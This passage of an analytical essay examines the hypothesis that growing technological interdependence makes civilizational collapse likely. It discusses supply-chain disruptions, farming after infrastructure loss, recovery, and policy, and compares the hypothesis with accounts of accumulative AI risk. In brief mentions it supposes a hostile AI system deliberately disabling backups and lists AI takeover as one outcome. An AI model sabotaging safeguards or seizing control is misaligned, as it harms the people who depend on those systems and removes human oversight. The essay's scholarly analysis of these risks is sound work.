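Other failures have been costlier. Elliott and colleagues describe two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998 that led 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants to close, reducing the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant cut off critical parts for Ericsson, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. The damage to the firm was permanent, but people could still buy phones from its competitors.

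Such disruptions are common. An industry study cited by Elliott and colleagues counted 1,069 supply chain disruptions worldwide in six months of 2018, or about six a day. This is a problem for Manheim's argument, which depends on failures being rare. He could reply that firms learn about their own suppliers from frequent local failures, but learn little about weaknesses shared by whole industries. His example of an industry-wide failure is an outage at Salesforce, a widely used service for managing customer contacts, which halted sales work in many industries. But that outage was also short, and it gave Salesforce's customers a warning.

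Crutchfield (2020), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, is more pessimistic about learning. Crutchfield argues that fragility is inevitable in complex systems built by people, and hidden because it comes from interactions that nobody designed. Tools for reducing risk can also create it. Investors used "portfolio insurance" to limit their losses, but it helped cause the stock market crash of October 1987. A decade later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund built on similar innovations, held about $100 billion in investments on $5 billion of its own assets and had to be rescued. Crutchfield thinks people have largely forgotten both episodes.

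These cases show that noticing a failure is not enough if people forget the lesson. They don't establish that fragility is inevitable, because Crutchfield selected systems that had failed and did not compare them with complex systems that had become safer. Crutchfield also says that a system close to a sudden change often fluctuates more than usual, so operators may be able to detect some failures in advance.

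AI could make fragility easier to find, which would weaken Manheim's most important assumption. In the 2018 draft, Manheim acknowledged that computer simulation might do this, and both versions mention formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. An AI system that searches code for flaws could extend such checks to the many programs that nobody has proved correct. But attackers can run the same search, and they need only one unrepaired machine, so faster discovery makes software safer only if repairs keep up. AI would help less with weaknesses outside the code. Evidence of the carmakers' dependence on Onahama was spread across the purchasing records of separate companies, which would have had to share information to find it.

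### Farming without modern infrastructure

Manheim's argument also requires that people be unable to go back to simpler systems. Farming is the most important test, because people can live without cloud software or metallic paint but not without food. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues estimated how a global loss of electrical infrastructure would affect harvests. A solar storm, high-altitude nuclear explosions, a pandemic or cyberattacks could cause such a loss.

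Researchers used a statistical model that relates yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat to temperature, moisture, soil, fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and mechanization. They estimated yields with the industrial inputs reduced or removed. In the scenario, farmers ration their remaining stocks of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel during the first year and have none left in the second phase.

| Period after the loss | Fall in yields, depending on the crop |
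|---|---|
| First year, with rationed stocks | 15–37% |
| Later, with no stocks left | 35–48% |

In this estimate, fields would produce 52% to 65% of their former yields even in the second phase. That would be a disaster with few precedents, but simpler agriculture would still work, although it would feed far fewer people.

The estimate may understate the difficulty of the transition. Farmers who use few machines today generally have the tools and skills to manage without them. Farmers on a highly mechanized farm that lost its fuel would have neither, which is the path dependence Manheim describes. A model based on differences in yields can't fully capture the time needed to breed draft animals, make plows and teach people to use them.

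A harvest also has to reach the people who need it. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* estimates that most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports after a loss of infrastructure. This estimate includes only the effect of smaller harvests, so a breakdown in shipping or payments would increase the loss. Countries that import much of their food could face famine even if the world still grew enough to feed several billion people.

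### From collapse to extinction

Halving the food supply could kill several times the 10% of humanity usually used as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors could do afterward.

In his 2018 draft, Manheim concedes that even after a near-complete collapse of food supplies, some self-sufficient group with enough genetic diversity to sustain a future society would probably survive. But he argues that the collapse would be gradual enough for people to fight over what was left. In a highly connected world, small groups would have trouble staying hidden. With the international order gone, attackers would have little reason to avoid huge risks, and the fighting could destroy more than anyone gained.

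The 2020 paper drops this step without replacing it. Its introduction still suggests that systemic failures might lead to extinction, but its detailed argument ends at the collapse of civilization, and its conclusion is mainly about global catastrophe.

The omitted step is a plausible account of how a famine could get worse, but it is a weak argument for extinction because the attackers would have to reach every viable group, including those on remote islands and in mountains. To do so they would need fuel, vehicles and communications, the systems whose failure started the collapse. A war early in the decline, while modern weapons still worked, would be more dangerous. But much of the killing would then come from a hazard already on the standard lists, though fragility would have caused it.

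*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether people could survive with no crops at all by scaling up other sources of food. This is a deliberately extreme case, more severe than nuclear war or climate change would be likely to cause, and it assumes that infrastructure is otherwise intact. Manheim's collapse is closer to the reverse, with the fields intact and the infrastructure gone, so this research doesn't settle the matter. The estimate by Moersdorf and colleagues is more relevant, and it implies that a great deal of food would remain.

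Surviving a collapse would not guarantee recovery. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) describes a theory from ecology in which rigid, highly connected systems collapse and then reorganize in a new form. The theory gives some reason to expect rebuilding, but forests regrow from seeds and neighboring forests. After a global industrial civilization collapsed, there would be no intact neighbor to supply machines or expertise. Survivors would still have libraries, scrap metal and the knowledge that such a civilization was possible.

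If technological development always produces fragility, a rebuilt civilization would eventually collapse again unless it developed differently. If each collapse left a 90% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering from seven in a row would be about 48%. A long enough series of collapses would therefore probably end humanity's prospects, even though a single collapse would be unlikely to. Repeated collapse links fragility to existential risk more strongly than the fight over food does, but only if survivors keep developing in the same way and each recovery has a real chance of failing.

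## What the hypothesis changes in policy and in the ranking of risks

Collapse through fragility can happen without an attacker, so its remedies differ from those for most of Bostrom's vulnerabilities. Manheim accepts that restricting technological development and strengthening global governance could plausibly reduce the risk a great deal. But he argues that neither preventive policing nor making people's motives more alike would help. For example, a dairy farm can add to fragility by moving its stock records to an online service, though nobody intends harm and there is nothing for the police to intercept.

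Manheim's conclusions are closer to Bostrom's than he suggests in his introduction, where he describes them as "strikingly different from, or even exactly contrary to" Bostrom's. Both writers favor global governance and think that changing motives would achieve little. They disagree mainly about policing. By Manheim's reasoning, policing might even add to the danger, although he does not argue this himself. A worldwide surveillance system would be one more large system that others depended on, and if every country used the same one, a single fault could disable it everywhere.

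Manheim asks instead for "explicit investment in technologies that promote resilience". For other research, which he takes to be the majority, he wants more thought about how each technology could fail and what else its failure would affect. He also recommends cheap efforts to find and reduce existing fragility. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but it judges technologies by their effect on fragility. Laser isotope separation worries Bostrom because someone could use it to make a bomb. Manheim would worry about irrigation software that runs on remote servers if farmers could not water their fields without it.

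Reviewing technologies one at a time can miss fragility, which often comes from how people combine them. A review of the car-paint pigment would have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger lay in everyone's reliance on one factory. Likewise, irrigation software is much safer on a farm that keeps its manual valves. Rules about backups and second suppliers may therefore do more good than decisions about which research to fund.

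Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that governments could maintain backups for critical infrastructure, divide it into modules so that failures stay contained, and preserve a variety of ways to respond to disruption. Since resilience is a public good, governments would probably have to pay for these measures or require them. Arnscheidt and colleagues also warn that any system built to govern complexity becomes part of it and could make things worse.

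To find the weak points, governments would need a record of what depends on what. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, which mentions Manheim's paper only in a list of four that had "critically discussed" Bostrom's suggestions, proposes a map of technologies like the "tech trees" in computer games, which show the inventions that each new one requires. The map is meant to locate Bostrom's black balls before anyone draws them, but it could also show which technologies support many others. It would still miss some important weaknesses. For example, it could show that car paint needs a pigment but not that a single factory makes all of that pigment.

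### Is fragility a fifth type of vulnerability?

Manheim calls fragility a "fifth possibility" beyond Bostrom's four types. But he compares underinvestment in resilience to Bostrom's example of severe global warming, which belongs to Type-2b, where many actors each do a little harm. If the comparison is exact, fragility is a new example of Type-2b rather than a fifth type.

Much of the fragility fits the pattern of a collective action problem, since a firm that drops a backup saves money by putting other people at risk, and would gain little by keeping the backup if other firms dropped theirs. As with emissions, a government that could make everyone follow the same rules might solve the problem.

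Fragility is harder to regulate than emissions. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a government can tax it by the ton. Buying from a particular supplier may be harmless or dangerous depending on who else buys there, and buyers often don't know who else does.

Better coordination would not remove this ignorance. A world government could end the underinvestment by ordering every firm to take precautions. But if nobody could find the weak points, it might order the wrong precautions and approve technologies that made collapse more likely. That would be a Type-0 vulnerability, in which well-coordinated and well-meaning people go ahead because they underestimate the harm.

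Fragility is therefore better understood as a mixture of Type-2b and Type-0 than as a fifth type. It involves bad incentives, as in Type-2b, because Manheim argues that robustness is a public good, and hidden danger, as in Type-0, because he assumes that fragility is hard to identify. His new point is that many technologies that are harmless alone can together create a vulnerability. The classification matters for policy because global governance can correct bad incentives, while hidden dangers also call for better ways of finding weak points and for general resilience against those that nobody finds.

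### Do simple scenarios get too much attention?

Manheim says that catastrophes with a specific cause are easier to understand and imagine than interacting failures or risks that nobody can clearly specify, and so get more attention. He does not say that fragility is more dangerous than nuclear war or engineered pandemics. He thinks it nearly certain that several kinds of failure could deprive humanity of its long-term future. He calls how to compare their importance, likelihood and tractability a key question, but his paper "proposes no answer" to it.

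Even the claim about attention is open to dispute. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, the user bgarfinkel observed that the existential risk community tends to worry more about risks that are harder to analyze. Ord's estimates fit this pattern, since he rated unforeseen human-made dangers as high as engineered pandemics and far above nuclear war.

An AI takeover is easy to imagine but hard to analyze, so both observations may be true. But at least one prominent ranking, Ord's, gives considerable weight to dangers that nobody can specify. Manheim's complaint is more convincing about research than about estimates, because an estimate of the risk from unforeseen dangers doesn't help researchers decide what to study.

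### One risk instead of a list

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer researchers more guidance. They divide global catastrophic risk into four parts:

- **Hazards** can come from outside human society, as asteroids do, or from within it, as nuclear weapons do.
- **Vulnerability** determines how much damage a hazard does.
- **Amplification** is the process by which the damage grows beyond the hazard's direct impact. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income.
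- **Latent risk** stays dormant until conditions change. If people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and then suddenly stopped, it would warm very quickly.

In the pigment case, the vulnerability existed long before the tsunami, but amplification began only when the factory closed and the shortage spread to carmakers on other continents.

Arnscheidt and colleagues see signs that vulnerability has been increasing, and they give three main reasons. First, the world is more interconnected. The number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare growing interconnection to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder much less likely to fall but means that if they do fall, they all fall at once. Second, the world is less diverse, with a few grains, companies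 and countries dominating food production. Third, people increasingly rely on technical systems that no individual fully understands.

They cite Manheim's warnings that critical infrastructure may be fragile and impossible to replace, and that losing older equipment and knowledge can make complexity irreversible. They also treat the loss of simpler alternatives as a latent risk, because people would feel its full effect only after a collapse. They adopt his account of path dependence, but not his prediction that collapse will become almost certain. Their agreement adds little evidence for that account, because on these points they rely on his reasoning and do not test it.

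As a rule of thumb, Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest speaking of one global catastrophic risk with many contributors instead of separate risks. This could change priorities. Suppose five hazards have chances of 10%, 5%, 2%, 2% and 1% of occurring this century, and each has a one in ten chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it occurs. The total risk of global catastrophe is then about 2%.

| Measure | Total risk afterward |
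|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Eliminate the most likely hazard | about 1% |
| Halve the chance that any hazard becomes a catastrophe | about 1% |

Strengthening food and power systems enough to halve that chance would be worth as much as eliminating the most likely hazard. But in a ranking by hazard, the benefit would be spread over five hazards, and the risk listed for each would fall by no more than half a percentage point. Someone who looked at one hazard at a time could easily undervalue the improvement.

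The example assumes that the same measures work against every hazard. This is plausible for volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, which would both threaten harvests, but less so for a hostile AI system, which might deliberately disable the backups. AI accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's table, so on his figures general resilience would do less to prevent existential catastrophe than the example suggests.

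### Risk factors and missing probabilities

A defender of hazard rankings can point out that Ord's approach already allows for indirect causes. In *The Precipice* he discusses "risk factors", which raise existential risk without having to cause a catastrophe themselves, and fragility fits this definition well. His main example is war between great powers, which might push countries to develop worse weapons and stop cooperating even if civilization survived it. He measures a factor's importance by how much total existential risk would fall if the factor were at its minimum.

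This reply shows that someone who ranks hazards can take fragility into account. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite *The Precipice* when they complain that lists of risks tend to confuse hazards with risk. That complaint is too strong for this book, which treats risk factors separately. But Ord's table still has no line for fragility, so a reader who sets priorities from the table alone will miss it. He could not simply add one, because the lines for pandemics, war and other hazards already include part of fragility's effect, and that part would be counted twice.

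A more practical objection is that a systemic view without probabilities gives funders little to rank. *Systemic Cascading Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the movement for failing to connect the effects of complexity with its ranking of causes. Doing so requires estimating how large those effects are. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that people neither know nor agree on the full set of possible outcomes or their likelihoods. They recommend collecting expert judgments with structured methods, which could at least produce rough estimates.

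A rough estimate of the probability may be enough to decide on cheap, specific measures. Suppose a government could keep manual controls ready across its power grid for $1 billion a year, and that these would prevent $1 trillion in losses if the automatic controls failed everywhere. The measure pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 1 in 1,000 a year, so officials only need to judge whether the probability is higher or lower than that.

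The objection is much stronger when a foundation has to choose between resilience and, say, vaccine research. Both may be worth their cost, so the foundation needs to know which reduces risk more per dollar, and neither Manheim nor Arnscheidt and colleagues can say. Hazard rankings are also uncertain, as the huge gap between estimates for engineered organisms shows, but they include specific estimates that a funder can dispute.

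### Accumulating risks from AI

Two philosophers have made arguments about AI that resemble Manheim's. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some event triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

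Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In the later stages of Kasirzadeh's process, as in Manheim's, resilience declines, a shock arrives, and failures spread from one system to another. Both papers also cite Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, although Kasirzadeh does not cite Manheim's paper. But Kasirzadeh starts from harms done by AI, while Manheim starts from useful technologies that work as intended. If developers prevented every harm in the 2040 scenario, Kasirzadeh's process would stop, but Manheim's could continue,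 because farmers who had relied on a safe and honest AI system for thirty years might no longer know how to run their farms without it.

The scenario does not fully support Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest disturbance could eventually be enough to cause collapse, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a severe shock even to a healthy society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent.

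Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more cautious, arguing only that an AI polycrisis leading to existential catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. A polycrisis is a group of crises that interact and do more harm together than they would separately. Bales calls Kasirzadeh's work complementary.

In Bales's model, the main mechanism is that society loses its capacity to respond to problems. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, just as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it, while disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what was wrong. Bales adds to Manheim's worry that automation will remove people from the process by giving reasons why they might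 fail to respond even while they remain in charge.

| | Manheim | Kasirzadeh | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Useful technologies that depend on one another | Harms from many AI systems | Interacting harms from AI |
| What weakens society | Hidden dependencies and lost alternatives | Loss of trust, security and economic stability | Loss of capacity to respond |
| Outcome | Complete collapse after a shock | Unrecoverable collapse after a triggering event | Extreme concentration of power, loss of human control, or AI takeover |
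| Strength of the claim | Almost certain if development continues indefinitely | No less plausible than a decisive catastrophe | Plausible enough to study |

None of Bales's three main outcomes requires machines or supply chains to stop working. A permanent dictatorship with reliable AI would be an existential catastrophe but not a collapse. Bales comes closest to Manheim by noting in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. Bales cites only one work by Manheim, a separate paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

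These differences affect what regulators should watch. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate bodies that monitor harms in each sector and share their data. Reports of harm would not reveal the kind of fragility that concerns Manheim, because a model that thousands of hospitals use without trouble generates no reports. Regulators would also have to ask how many hospitals could keep working if that model went offline. Bales suggests focusing on the danger of concentrated power. More competition among AI companies might reduce both that danger and correlated failures, provided the competing models did not share flaws.

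### A weaker version of the hypothesis

The EA Forum's topic page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* quotes Manheim's hypothesis and then gives a weaker version, in which collapse may not be inevitable. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, could still have as much reason to worry about collapse as about extinction. Rebuilding an industrial civilization even once would be very difficult, and each further collapse could make the next recovery harder. A rebuilt society might also have much worse values than the present one.

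This version is easier to defend because it requires only that collapse be likely enough, and recovery doubtful enough, for collapse to add significantly to existential risk. Fragility need not keep rising, and collapse need not become almost certain. For example, if collapse were ten times as likely as extinction, and one collapse in ten permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the two would contribute equally to existential risk.

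The weaker version applies to collapse from any cause, including a nuclear war or a pandemic. It supports giving more attention to recovery, for instance by preserving seeds, tools and technical manuals. To justify making fragility itself a priority, defenders of this version also have to show that growing interdependence makes collapse more likely or recovery harder. Manheim's account of path dependence gives them a reason to expect harder recoveries, since survivors who had lost simpler technologies would have to reinvent them before rebuilding the ones that depend on them.
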